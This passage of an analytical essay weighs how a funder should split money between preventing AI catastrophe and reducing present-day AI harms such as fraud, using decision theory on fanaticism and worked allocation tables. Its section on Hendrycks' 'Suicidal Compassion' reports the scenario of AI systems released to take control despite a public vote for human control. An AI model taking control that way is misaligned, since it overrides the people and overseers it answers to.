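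This complication disappears under the Kelly objective. As risk aversion approaches 1, B₁ approaches zero and the hurdle returns to 1. With logarithmic utility, each catastrophe and each programme reduces utility by a fixed amount, whatever else society does. A government with that objective could therefore judge large programmes one at a time, if it could afford them all and the programmes didn't affect one another's risks.

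For a philanthropic funder, the effect on society's wealth hardly matters, because a billion dollars is only about 0.003% of American GDP. The other risks still matter. A separate threat to consumption makes prevention more valuable when risk aversion is above 1, because the future would be poorer and each further loss would hurt more. But a separate threat of extinction makes prevention less valuable, so if humanity has a 10% chance of dying out from another cause at about the same time, saving it from AI is worth about 10% less.

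### The missing choice between two kinds of AI harm

All these models compare safety with consumption or growth, and none divides a safety budget between catastrophic AI risk and present-day AI harm. In Jones's spending model, a dollar not spent on reducing extinction risk goes to ordinary consumption. For a funder with 100 units, that dollar goes to work such as audits or help for fraud victims, which might do much more good than ordinary consumption. If a dollar of control research produces $2 of benefit and a dollar of fraud prevention produces $4, both pass a cost-benefit test, but the funder should put the next dollar into fraud prevention.

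The value-of-life method could include both programmes because it measures them in the same unit. By Jones's figures, a 1% chance of extinction at the end of a decade is equivalent to losing about 1.2 years of consumption. Suppose present-day AI harms cost 5% of consumption a year. Ignoring discounting, they add up to half a year of consumption over ten years. If each doubling of spending removes the same share of either loss, the catastrophe programme should get 71 of the 100 units. But if the present-day harms would last 40 years and the spending would reduce them throughout, they add up to two years of consumption, and the catastrophe programme should get only 38 units. The split therefore depends heavily on how long today's harms would last, which none of these models includes.

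Extinction would affect everyone, while fraud and discrimination fall on particular people, many of them poor. Under logarithmic utility, losing $1,000 hurts a person who lives on $10,000 a year nearly six times as much as it hurts the average American. A model with one representative consumer counts the two losses equally and so undervalues the present-harm programme. Jones makes the related point that poor people have more to gain from growth and may be willing to accept more catastrophic risk for it. A funder can give poorer victims' losses more weight, but deciding whose tolerance for extinction risk should count is harder, because the same choice applies to everyone.

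## Testing the allocation for fanaticism

Jones's main results count only people alive today. A funder who also counts everyone who might live later might divide the budget far more unevenly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that humanity could thrive on Earth for another billion years, so lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percent might matter 100 times as much as saving a million lives directly. As Kowalczyk notes in *Saving Fanaticism*, Bostrom doesn't necessarily endorse that conclusion. Bostrom's figures imply about 10^16 future lives, or 1.25 million for every person alive now.

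The table applies this to the earlier budget example, in which present-day harms are certain to destroy 5% of the value of today's society.

| Value of what extinction would destroy, compared with today's society | Units for the catastrophe programme if the risk is 1% | Units if the risk is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 17 | 0.002 |
| 10 times | 67 | 0.02 |
| 100 times | 95 | 0.2 |
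| 1.25 million times | Almost 100 | 96 |

In the last row, a one-in-a-million risk receives 96 of the 100 units. If the future could be a thousand times larger, a one-in-a-billion risk would receive the same share. A funder who finds this unacceptable needs to justify a point beyond which larger stakes no longer make up for smaller probabilities, and every such point that philosophers have proposed has serious drawbacks.

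### What makes a choice fanatical

*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) distinguishes positive from negative fanaticism. Positive fanaticism holds that for any good outcome and any probability above zero, there is a finite good large enough that a chance of it at that probability is better than the first outcome for certain. Negative fanaticism holds that for any loss and any probability above zero, there is a finite loss large enough that suffering the first loss for certain is better than risking the second at that probability. Anyone who maximizes expected value is committed to both if there is no limit to how good or bad things can get.

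A sacrifice can be reasonable rather than fanatical even if it will probably turn out to be pointless. Russell describes a woman with a slight cough who misses her mother's birthday because she might have COVID-19 and her grandfather will be there. She probably has an allergy, but staying at home is sensible. Fanaticism goes further because it sets no lower limit on the probability that the sacrifice will matter.

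### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Such a limit is hard to set without creating problems elsewhere. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 99.8%. Each further trade also multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 693 trades the probability is about 50%. After 50,000 it is less than 1 in 10^21, and the person almost certainly dies that night.

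Each trade looks good, but the whole series looks terrible. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have at least one of these properties:

- A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough gain. This is nearly the same as positive fanaticism.
- A timid theory sometimes allows a person to turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
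- A non-transitive theory denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

The proof starts with a theory that isn't timid. Under such a theory, some payoff is always large enough to justify a slightly lower probability, so the devil can lower the probability step by step to any level. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, which makes the theory reckless.

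A timid funder would at some point have to choose a project with a 50% chance of success over one with a 49.95% chance, even if the second would do a million times as much good. Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity implausible for many kinds of goods. They are especially doubtful about timidity over bad outcomes, because extra years of suffering don't seem to matter less as they add up. This makes timidity harder to defend for a safety funder, whose job is mostly to prevent bad outcomes.

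### How growth and survival compare

The Kelly criterion limits recklessness because the stake never exceeds the probability of winning, however large the prize. This protection depends partly on being able to choose the stake. The logarithm has no upper limit, so in principle it can still favour reckless gambles when a person can only take or leave them. Suppose a society can either double its value for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of a much larger prize, and loses nothing if the gamble fails. The logarithm favours the gamble once the prize multiplies the society's value by more than 10^301,030. The observable universe has fewer than 10^100 atoms, so no real prize is likely to be that large.

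Losses raise a different problem because extinction could leave nothing. The logarithm gives that outcome the infinite penalty described earlier, which is strictly speaking worse than negative fanaticism, since negative fanaticism only compares finite losses. Setting a floor on the value left after extinction removes the problem in practice. If the floor were one trillionth of today's value, a logarithmic funder would give up only about 0.003% of society's value to remove a one-in-a-million risk of extinction.

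None of Samuelson's three investors avoids both forms of fanaticism. Tom's square-root utility has no ceiling, so a large enough gain can always tempt him, although total loss lowers his utility by only a finite amount. Harriet's utility has a ceiling but falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Starting from 100, she would refuse any gamble with more than a 1% chance of falling to 1, whatever the prize. Dick's logarithmic utility is unlimited in both directions. A funder who wants limits on both sides has to choose a utility function with a floor and a ceiling, and justify where each is set.

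Minimizing the probability of ruin is more extreme than any of these. A negative fanatic gives up a guaranteed benefit only when the possible loss is large enough, but someone who cares only about ruin will give up anything for any reduction in its probability. They should never eat in a restaurant, in case they are carrying a new disease that could end humanity. Suppose a funder with this goal could make one grant that would lower the chance of extinction by one in a quadrillion or another that would end AI-assisted fraud worldwide. The funder must choose the first, unless ending fraud would lower the chance of extinction by more. Nobody can estimate effects that small, so the budget would depend on guesses, and well-measured benefits to victims would count for nothing.

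Setting a maximum acceptable chance of ruin confines this problem to the limit itself. If the limit is 2%, a society at 2.001% would have to give up almost anything to get below it. Once at 1.999%, its only reason to reduce the risk further would be the ordinary benefits of doing so.

### The case for accepting fanaticism

In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000. The donor can buy bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or fund research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the distant future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, the research might allow infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson's intuition favours the bednets, but he argues that rejecting fanaticism has four consequences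 that are harder to accept.

Someone who rejects fanaticism has to turn down some of the devil's attractive trades. They also have trouble treating choices consistently at different scales. Someone who prefers a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people to saving one for certain should presumably also prefer a 1% chance of saving a million to saving 1,000 for certain, since both numbers are 1,000 times larger. An opponent of fanaticism has to treat such pairs differently at some scale, or else let an absurdly small difference in probability decide between the options.

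A third consequence is that distant events can affect the choice. Suppose a funder's utility levels off as the number of good lives in history, N, grows, following the formula N/(N + 100 billion). The funder can add a billion good lives for certain or take a 1.3% chance of adding 100 billion. The certain option is better if there have been 100 billion good lives so far, but the gamble is better if there have been 500 billion. New evidence about the population of ancient Egypt could therefore change a decision about the future, even though that decision cannot affect the ancient Egyptians.

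Finally, the funder may have to choose the certain option while ignorant of the past, even though they know they would prefer the gamble whatever they learned about it. Wilkinson considers this deeply irrational.

Wilkinson cites evidence that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities, which weakens the objection that fanaticism is too counterintuitive to be true. Jurors were about as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of being a false positive as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. Many people also considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. However, this evidence doesn't show that a better-trained intuition would favour the positronium research.

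Kowalczyk offers an argument that depends less on strange cases. A volcano threatens two islands, one with one inhabitant and one with four. A rescue boat can certainly reach the first but has only a one-in-three chance of reaching the second. Suppose the captain doesn't know who is on which island. Each of the five people then has a 3 in 15 chance of rescue if the boat heads for the small island and a 4 in 15 chance if it heads for the large one, so everyone would want it to head for the large one. It shouldn't matter which people are on each island, so the large island is also the better choice when the captain knows who is where.

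The same reasoning works with any numbers. Trying to rescue the large island is better whenever its population multiplied by the chance of reaching it exceeds the small island's population, so a tiny chance of saving a vast number of people can be better than saving many for certain. The argument doesn't assume utilitarianism, and it allows individuals to ignore tiny risks in their own lives, but it rules out ignoring tiny probabilities when judging what is best overall.

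Kowalczyk also offers a more charitable explanation than Wilkinson's for why people resist such conclusions. Suppose an expert says that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, which is 1.25 lives on average. If the expert's probability could be too high or too low by just 1 in 100 quadrillion, the true average could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, and the donor can't tell whether the donation is better than saving one person for certain. Estimates for AI grants have much wider margins of error. A grantmaker who thinks a project lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion usually can't rule out that it does nothing or raises the risk. A funder can therefore accept fanaticism in principle and still distrust almost every fanatical proposal.

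### Why the argument remains unsettled

Russell examines a related argument by Beckstead and Thomas, which assumes separability, the principle that events in a distant galaxy shouldn't affect which option is better here. Suppose one option gives a 98% chance of 1,000 happy lives, and another gives one happy life in the other 2% of cases. The first is obviously better. Now suppose that a distant galaxy will contain one happy life exactly when the first option succeeds. Counting both places, the choice is between a 98% chance of 1,001 lives and the certainty of one. By separability the first option must still be better, so the funder has in effect accepted one of the devil's trades, and repeating the argument leads to fanaticism.

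But separability conflicts with an even more basic principle, stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Suppose a lottery W creates two happy lives with probability one half, four with probability one quarter, eight with probability one eighth, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but create one fewer life in each case. W dominates both, so separability implies that two copies of W, one here and one far away, are better than X here and Y far away.

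Russell then connects the lotteries with an extra coin toss. On heads, X creates one life, and Y creates twice as many as W would have, minus one. On tails, they swap. Each still creates one, three, seven or more lives with the correct probabilities, but together they always create exactly as many as two copies of W, so the pair can't also be worse.

The contradiction requires a lottery with no upper limit on its payoffs, and safety funders don't face such lotteries. If separability applies only to lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, the argument for fanaticism can be rebuilt with stronger supporting assumptions. Russell calls the situation unstable because plausible general principles count against fanaticism while restricted versions of them support it. Russell declines to say whether fanaticism is true.

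### Small changes to a large risk

Most of these examples involve a tiny chance of something enormous. A safety grant instead makes a tiny change to a chance that is not itself tiny. It might lower the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.999%, for example. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that nearly all practical cases have this form, including voting, and that two standard remedies for fanaticism don't necessarily help in such cases.

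One remedy is to cap the value any future can have. Suppose extinction scores 0, the cap is 1, and a future in which humanity survives scores 0.99. Lowering the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.999% then adds about 0.0000099 to the expected score. A programme that closed a thousandth of the gap between the surviving future and the cap would add only 0.000009. Because improvements near the cap add so little to the score, a cap can reduce the present-harm programme's share instead of protecting it.

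Tarsney proves that a stricter rule, always choosing some sure improvement over any sufficiently small change in probability, can take a funder through a series of supposed improvements back to the starting point. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures, and the funder always prefers one extra unit of value in every future to any benefit, however large, in just one of them. The first swap adds one unit to every future and takes 1,000 units from the first future. The second adds one unit to every future and takes 1,000 from the second future, and so on. The funder prefers each swap to the status quo, but after 1,000 swaps every future has gained 1,000 units and lost 1,000.

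The proof assumes only that rational preferences aren't circular, that a better certain outcome is preferable to a worse one, and that any outcome could be better or worse still. A milder version of the problem can arise in safety budgets. A foundation that always chose a sure benefit over a cut of 0.1 percentage points in extinction risk would, after 100 decisions, have turned down a total cut of about ten points, which it might never have agreed to do in a single decision.

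Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should hold that rationality requires neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical preferences. On this view, a funder may have no settled ranking of some safe and risky options. This seems the most reasonable response to the arguments so far, but it doesn't settle how to divide the 100 units. Two funders with the same evidence could divide them very differently without either making a mistake.

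### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Some philosophers, including Bradley Monton, propose ignoring outcomes that are unlikely enough, much as people ignore the small risk of being killed when they cross the road. The simplest version sets a threshold, such as 1 in 10,000, and treats anything less likely as impossible. But the result depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. A 1% chance of an AI catastrophe counts in full if it is treated as one scenario, but is ignored if it is split into 200 scenarios of 0.005% each.

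A better version is tail discounting, which ranks all of an option's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice at each end. Splitting a scenario into pieces then makes no difference. The philosopher Petra Kosonen explains in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* that the method still has a serious flaw, because someone who follows it can end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

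Tail discounting also barely shrinks the catastrophe programme. If the discounted slice is 0.01% and extinction risk is 5%, nearly all of that risk lies outside the slice, so a reduction from 5% to 4.999% counts in full. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen argues that discounting small probabilities doesn't undermine the case for giving priority to the far future.

A funder could instead apply the threshold to the difference that each grant makes, but this has an absurd result when many small efforts add up. Suppose an asteroid is approaching, and there are 500,000 cheap defences that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of stopping it. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 would rule out launching any of them, even though launching them all would stop the asteroid with a probability above 99% if they work independently.

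Safety grants have the same structure. An online summary of Kosonen's paper gives a deliberately conservative estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. At the same rate, Redwood Research's $36 million grant would lower it by about 1 in 2.8 million. A funder who ignored probabilities below one in a million would give the grant no value, but would count the $1 billion programme that included it in full. It makes more sense to judge the programme as a whole and then check what each grant adds to it, since other donors might have paid for the same work anyway.

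Kokotajlo (2018) argues in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that it is hard to find a view that rejects the main projects for protecting the far future without also rejecting seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But Kokotajlo also considers it naive, amid so much disagreement, to insist that preventing extinction should come before everything else even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

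### The charge against the catastrophe programme

Many critics of AI safety spending make a complaint related to fanaticism, though they rarely use the word in this technical sense. Genetic Literacy Project's *Longtermism and AI* (2023) reports warnings that an obsession with extinction distracts from data theft and biased algorithms. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more concerned that some people will use AI to oppress, hurt and kill others. *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, an essay on computer scientist Cal Newport's website, treats the attack on Hugging Face as typical of the near-term harm to fear, "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

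The experiments described earlier found that reading about extinction doesn't make people dismiss present harms. The worry about budgets remains, though, because a large enough future makes present suffering almost irrelevant to how the budget is divided. In the last row of the table, with a one-in-a-million risk, doubling the damage from present-day harms would raise their share only from 4 units to 7.

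Defenders reply that the risk from AI is far higher than one in a million, and most researchers in the 2024 survey put it at 10% or more. If those researchers are even roughly right, someone who worries about AI isn't like the donor funding positronium research. The critics can fairly answer that no single budget removes the whole risk. Whether a grant is a long shot depends on how much it lowers the risk, which the survey didn't measure.

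A calculation with Kosonen's figure shows why the distinction matters. Lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 would save, on average, 80,000 of the eight billion people alive today. At the American value of a life, this reduction would be worth about $34 billion to Americans alone, or 34 times its $1 billion cost. But Wilkinson cites an estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation prevents a child's death for about $3,710. At that price, $1 billion would prevent about 270,000 deaths, if the charity could use so much money equally well. The safety programme easily passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but it would save fewer people alive today than spending the same money on bednets.

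Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley made the first half of this case in 2023, arguing that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they use standard cost-benefit analysis and give no weight to future generations. Their argument is a good answer to the objection that all such spending rests on speculation about the distant future. But it doesn't support giving all the resources to the catastrophe programme, and it depends on how much the spending lowers the risk.

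Concern for future generations could still change the allocation, even for a funder who isn't a fanatic. Suppose the funder counts every life equally but is very unsure how much good and bad there is in the parts of the world it can't affect, such as the lives of people and animals in the past. If extreme values are likely enough, that uncertainty can make a long shot stochastically dominate a safe option, and almost every decision theory then favours the long shot. For this to happen, the long shot's chance of success must exceed roughly the safe benefit divided by the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the uncertain background value. The value of the future at stake must also be far larger than that gap.

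For a safe benefit of 270,000 lives, a spread equal to 10 billion lives gives a threshold of 1 in 37,000, which the safety programme's probability of 1 in 100,000 doesn't meet. A spread equal to a trillion lives lowers the threshold to 1 in 3.7 million, which the programme easily meets. Whether the programme passes therefore depends mainly on how much the funder thinks animals matter. That seems an odd basis for an AI budget, but the test does set a minimum probability, below which dominance no longer requires anyone to choose the low-probability option, however much is at stake.

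### How improbable a disaster must be

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) applies a principle of ordinary safety practice, that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. Price was responding to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. Price argues that the editors couldn't have had the expertise to dismiss leading researchers' warnings with the confidence that such a large risk demands. Wrongly ignoring a danger of extinction would be far worse than wrongly worrying about one, so those who want to dismiss the danger bear a heavier burden of proof.

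The space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed seven people, shows how institutions get this wrong. Engineers had warned that the rubber seals in its rockets could fail in cold weather, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the chance was closer to 1 in 100. Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk from AI.

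If the acceptable probability of a disaster fell in strict proportion to the number of deaths, NASA's target for seven people would become about 1 in 114 trillion for eight billion. It would fall no further if only people alive today were counted. But if it kept falling as the imagined future population grew, the principle would turn into negative fanaticism. Price doesn't say whether the aviation figure should apply to each new AI system, each year or the technology's whole development, which greatly affects how strict the figure is.

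Price's principle is more useful for deciding which risks deserve investigation than for dividing money among them, because a risk can far exceed the principle's threshold even when no available project reduces it. Price also rejects the choice between present and future risks and recommends studying them together, partly to avoid wasting resources on narrow specialisation.

### Risking extinction for a vast gain

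Counting a vast future has so far favoured preventing extinction, but it can also favour risking it. Hendrycks (2026) warns in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, could accept a risk of human extinction for the chance of a universe full of blissful AI systems. In his example, the public votes to keep people in control of AI. Utilitarians who thought this would deprive AI systems of an enormous amount of future wellbeing might be tempted to release AIs that could take control anyway.

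Suppose such a future would contain 1,000 times as much wellbeing as one that people control, and a failed attempt would leave nothing. Someone maximizing expected wellbeing would accept up to a 99.9% chance of failure. Ignoring tiny probabilities offers little protection here, because these aren't tiny. Capping the value of any future at twice that of the one people control would help more. It would limit the acceptable risk to 50%, which is still very high.

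The Kelly criterion helps only if the funder measures the right thing. The logarithm of human population falls without limit as humanity dies out, but the logarithm of total wellbeing might rise if AI systems replaced people and flourished. Even certain human extinction could then count as growth. A funder can rule this out by defining ruin as human extinction, but that definition is a moral judgment about whose lives count and can't be derived mathematically.

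There is little evidence that people in AI companies would take such a gamble. Hendrycks relies partly on an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. He also cites company leaders' ties to effective altruism through marriages and shared houses, but these are weak evidence of what anyone would do. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction, but argues that being willing to risk it is dangerous enough.

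As an alternative, Hendrycks proposes weighting each person's wellbeing by how closely connected they are to the decision-maker, just as parents care more for their own children. This would make it much harder to justify replacing humanity with AI. Applied to a safety budget, it could also give less weight to strangers, including many of the fraud and discrimination victims the present-harm programme is meant to help.

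## One budget divided under four rules

Two funders can divide the same money differently because they follow different rules or because they use different estimates. An invented example separates the two causes. A funder has 100 units and spends x on the catastrophe programme and 100 − x on present-day harm. The four rules are to maximize expected value, to maximize expected log value (the Kelly objective), to minimize the chance of ruin, and to keep that chance below a cap.

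### The curves and the best split

Without any spending, the chance of catastrophe over the period is δ₀ and present-day harm destroys a share h₀ of the period's welfare. Both are 1%. Spending lowers them along the same kind of curve:

catastrophe risk = δ₀ × (0.5 + 0.5e^(−x/50))

present-day loss = h₀ × (0.5 + 0.5e^(−(100 − x)/50))

This is the risk function from Jones, with the baseline assumption that money can remove half of the risk. The first 50 units remove 63% of that half, and the next 50 remove 63% of what is left of it. Spending the whole budget on catastrophe risk would lower it from 1% to 0.57%. Real programmes are unlikely to work equally well, but assuming they do means any difference in the answers comes from the rules.

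Let w be the weight of a catastrophe relative to losing the period's whole welfare. The funder wants w × catastrophe risk + present-day loss to be as small as possible. At the best split, the last unit does equally well in either programme:

wδ₀e^(−x/50) = h₀e^(−(100 − x)/50)

Taking logarithms and solving for x gives

x = 50 + 25 ln(wδ₀/h₀)

If the answer is below 0 or above 100, one programme gets the whole budget. The formula adds the two losses, which is accurate to within about half a unit here.

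Doubling w or δ₀ moves about 17 units to the catastrophe programme. Raising that programme's share from 0 units to 100 takes a 55-fold increase in wδ₀/h₀. Estimates of AI risk differ by far more than that, so the whole budget can easily go to one side.

### What the rules recommend

Under expected value, w is the number of periods of welfare that a catastrophe would destroy. Under log value, w is ln(1/ρ), the weight derived earlier for a catastrophe that leaves residual value ρ.

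| Rule | Assumption | Units for catastrophe | Units for present-day harm | Remaining catastrophe risk | Remaining present-day loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | w = 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.68% | 0.68% |
| Expected value | w = 4 | 85 | 15 | 0.59% | 0.87% |
| Expected value | w above 7.4 | 100 | 0 | 0.57% | 1% |
| Log value | ρ = 0.1 | 71 | 29 | 0.62% | 0.78% |
| Log value | ρ = 0.01 | 88 | 12 | 0.59% | 0.89% |
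| Log value | ρ = one in a million | 100 | 0 | 0.57% | 1% |
| Minimize ruin | None needed | 100 | 0 | 0.57% | 1% |
| Cap on ruin | At most 0.7% | 46 | 54 | 0.70% | 0.67% |
| Cap on ruin | At most 0.5% | Impossible | | | |

The cap of 0.7% gives the catastrophe programme less money than any other rule in the table, although it sounds strict. A funder who follows it stops once the risk falls to 0.7%, and an equal split lowers the risk slightly further. The cap of 0.5% cannot be met because money can remove only half of the risk, however much the funder spends.

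Different rules can produce the same split. A funder who gives 88 units to the catastrophe programme may be maximizing log value with a floor of ρ = 1%, or maximizing expected value and counting 4.6 periods of lost welfare. The log-value funder gives the whole budget to the catastrophe programme once ρ falls below about 1 in 1,600.

Minimizing ruin also has a published version. Nick Bostrom's "Maxipok" principle recommends maximizing the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) objects with a case in which small terrorist groups could use bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but would make civilization permanently 5% less valuable. The paper splits the effect of any such choice into two parts:

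change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

where P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, K is the value of the future if humanity avoids it, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean without and with the new government. The result is 0.01 − 0.05, a net loss of 4%, but Maxipok still recommends the government. A log-value funder would agree with Maxipok only if extinction left less than about 0.6% of value.

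*Beyond Existential Risk* rejects the view that nearly every future is either close to worthless or close to the best possible, partly because different groups may end up dividing the future's resources. Maxipok would do little harm if that view were true. The budget example has the same problem on a smaller scale, because a funder who minimizes ruin ignores present-day loss. That funder would move from 88 units to 100, which lowers the catastrophe risk by about 0.02 percentage points and raises present-day loss by about 0.1.

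### Changing the starting risk

The rules react very differently to a new estimate of the starting risk δ₀. The table gives the units for the catastrophe programme.

| Starting risk | Expected value, w = 1 | Log value, ρ = 0.01 | Minimize ruin | Cap of 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 31 | 100 | 0 |
| 1% | 50 | 88 | 100 | 46 |
| 10% | 100 | 100 | 100 | Impossible |

The cap is the rule most sensitive to the starting risk. It requires no spending if that risk is 0.7% or less, and the funder can't meet it if the risk is above about 1.2%. Minimizing ruin gives the same split at any starting risk, but only because the rule doesn't depend on how large the risk is.

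A range from 0.1% to 10% is reasonable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey on the risk of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert gave it a 0.08% chance by 2030 if AI progress is slow, and 10% by 2100 if progress is rapid.

It would be a mistake to put those percentages into the formula, though, because they describe a different event from the one the formula assumes. A catastrophe that destroyed exactly a tenth of society's value would have a log weight of only about 0.1. With that weight and a 1% chance of catastrophe, the catastrophe programme would get nothing instead of 88 units.

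*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates catastrophe from ruin by multiplying the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that it becomes existential. If there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and one catastrophe in ten is beyond recovery, the chance of ruin by this route is 1%. The paper adds that preventing some catastrophes changes the mix of those that remain. For example, a programme that halved the chance of catastrophe by stopping only the recoverable kind would be a great achievement, but it would leave the chance of ruin at 1%.

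The assumed present-day loss h₀, 1% of consumption, needs the same scrutiny. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, including crime that didn't involve AI. That is about 0.1% of American consumption, so unreported fraud, discrimination and other harms would have to account for most of the 1%. If h₀ were 0.1%, even an expected-value funder with w = 1 would give all 100 units to the catastrophe programme.

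Both losses also depend on how fast AI advances. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects reported cybercrime losses of $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, about one and a half times as much. The forecast chance of catastrophe by 2030 rises more than twelvefold, from 0.08% to 1%. If cybercrime is a fair guide to other present-day harms, a funder who came to expect rapid progress should move about 53 units to the catastrophe programme, or as many as the limits allow. The forecast chance of catastrophe by 2100 rises only fivefold, from 2% to 10%, and using it instead reduces the move to about 30 units.

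### Changing what money can do

At a starting risk of 1% and a residual value of 0.01, the catastrophe programme gets 88 units if money can remove half of the risk. It gets 48 if money can remove only a tenth of the risk, and nothing if money can remove only a hundredth. How quickly spending reduces the risk matters less in this case. If the programme needed four times as much money for the same reduction, its allocation would fall only from 88 units to 86, because the early units would reduce the risk by less but the later ones would stay useful for longer. An expected-value funder with w = 1 would instead cut the programme from 50 units to 25.

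The example assumes that the full budget cuts catastrophe risk by 43%. That happens to be close to the cut in Gan's laboratory model, but the similarity is not evidence that a foundation could achieve as much. For a funder who must decide now, it is more useful to know that committing a fixed share to safety before anyone knows how well the research works loses little in the cases Gan tested, unless the research also makes AI more capable.

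The best split also depends on the size of the budget. *Frequently asked questions*, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities wrote about a fund it runs, argues against publishing one ideal split because donors use up the best opportunities first. With a residual value of 0.01, the example's first 76 units go to the catastrophe programme and the rest is split equally between the two programmes. A budget of 50 units therefore goes entirely to catastrophe, while a budget of 400 gives it 238, or 60%. Since other people's spending also uses up opportunities, a small donor should start from total spending in both fields and favour catastrophe only while it has received less than 76 units more than present-day risks.

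A moderate error in the split loses little of the benefit. A funder who gave the catastrophe programme 70 units instead of 88 would still get 97% of the benefit of the best split, and one who divided the money equally would get 88%. Rethink Priorities likewise acknowledges that many allocations close to its own are probably just as defensible.

Having many small problems to prevent can make it harder for a government to justify preventing a big one, though this doesn't apply to a foundation with a much smaller budget. Martin and Pindyck give an example with a risk aversion of 4, in which preventing each of many small catastrophes costs 0.5% of consumption and society would pay up to 1% of consumption to prevent each one. By their formula, spending 5% to prevent a large catastrophe is then worthwhile only if society would pay at least 8.7% to prevent it.

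### When present-day harm raises catastrophe risk

So far, spending on present-day harm has had no effect on the chance of ruin, but it would on the accumulative path that Kasirzadeh describes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already proposed that documented effects of AI, especially on power and information security, make other existential risks more likely. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and traces possible causes, but dividing a budget also requires an estimate of how large the effect is.

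Let s be the share of the 1% catastrophe risk that comes through present-day harm and shrinks in proportion to it. The chance of ruin becomes

1% × [(1 − s)(0.5 + 0.5e^(−x/50)) + s(0.5 + 0.5e^(−(100 − x)/50))]

and the split that minimizes it is

x = 50 + 25 ln((1 − s)/s)

This drops below 100 once s exceeds about 12%. The other rules move as well:

| Share of catastrophe risk that comes through present-day harm | Minimize ruin | Log value, ρ = 0.01 | Expected value, w = 1 | Cap of 0.7% |
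|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 88 | 50 | 46 |
| 10% | 100 | 76 | 45 | 45 |
| 20% | 85 | 66 | 40 | 43 |
| 30% | 71 | 58 | 35 | 41 |
| 50% | 50 | 41 | 23 | 29 |

At a share of 20%, a funder who cares only about ruin still spends 15 units on reducing present-day harm. This lowers the chance of ruin only slightly, from 0.654% to 0.647%, but it reduces present-day loss from 1% to 0.87%. The funder's rule doesn't include this large benefit to victims.

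The table probably overstates the case for the present-harm programme as a whole, because it assumes that every kind of present-day harm contributes equally to the risk of catastrophe. Refunding a fraud victim does less to prevent a collapse than securing a power grid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists measures that could help society absorb shocks, including screening orders for synthetic DNA, protocols for responding to cyberattacks and media literacy programmes, but finds that current efforts are uneven and largely untested. So even if the link between present-day harms and catastrophe is strong, the projects meant to weaken it may do very little.

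*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that institutions that depend on AI may protect people less well against catastrophe, and that a catastrophe could in turn speed up humanity's loss of control. The example leaves out any such feedback because it includes only the effect of present-day harm on catastrophe.

### A checklist for judging an allocation

Anyone can run the formula backwards to find the weight that a split implies:

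w = (h₀/δ₀) × e^((x − 50)/25)

If the two starting figures are equal, giving 70 units to catastrophe implies a weight of 2.2, and giving it 10 implies a weight of 0.2. A foundation that chose the 70–30 split while saying that catastrophe would destroy centuries of welfare must also hold another belief, perhaps that the risk is small or that money does little to reduce it. Five questions help identify that belief.

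1. How much value would remain after the worst outcome? Under log value, lowering this floor from a tenth to 1 in 1,600 moves the catastrophe programme from 71 units to 100.
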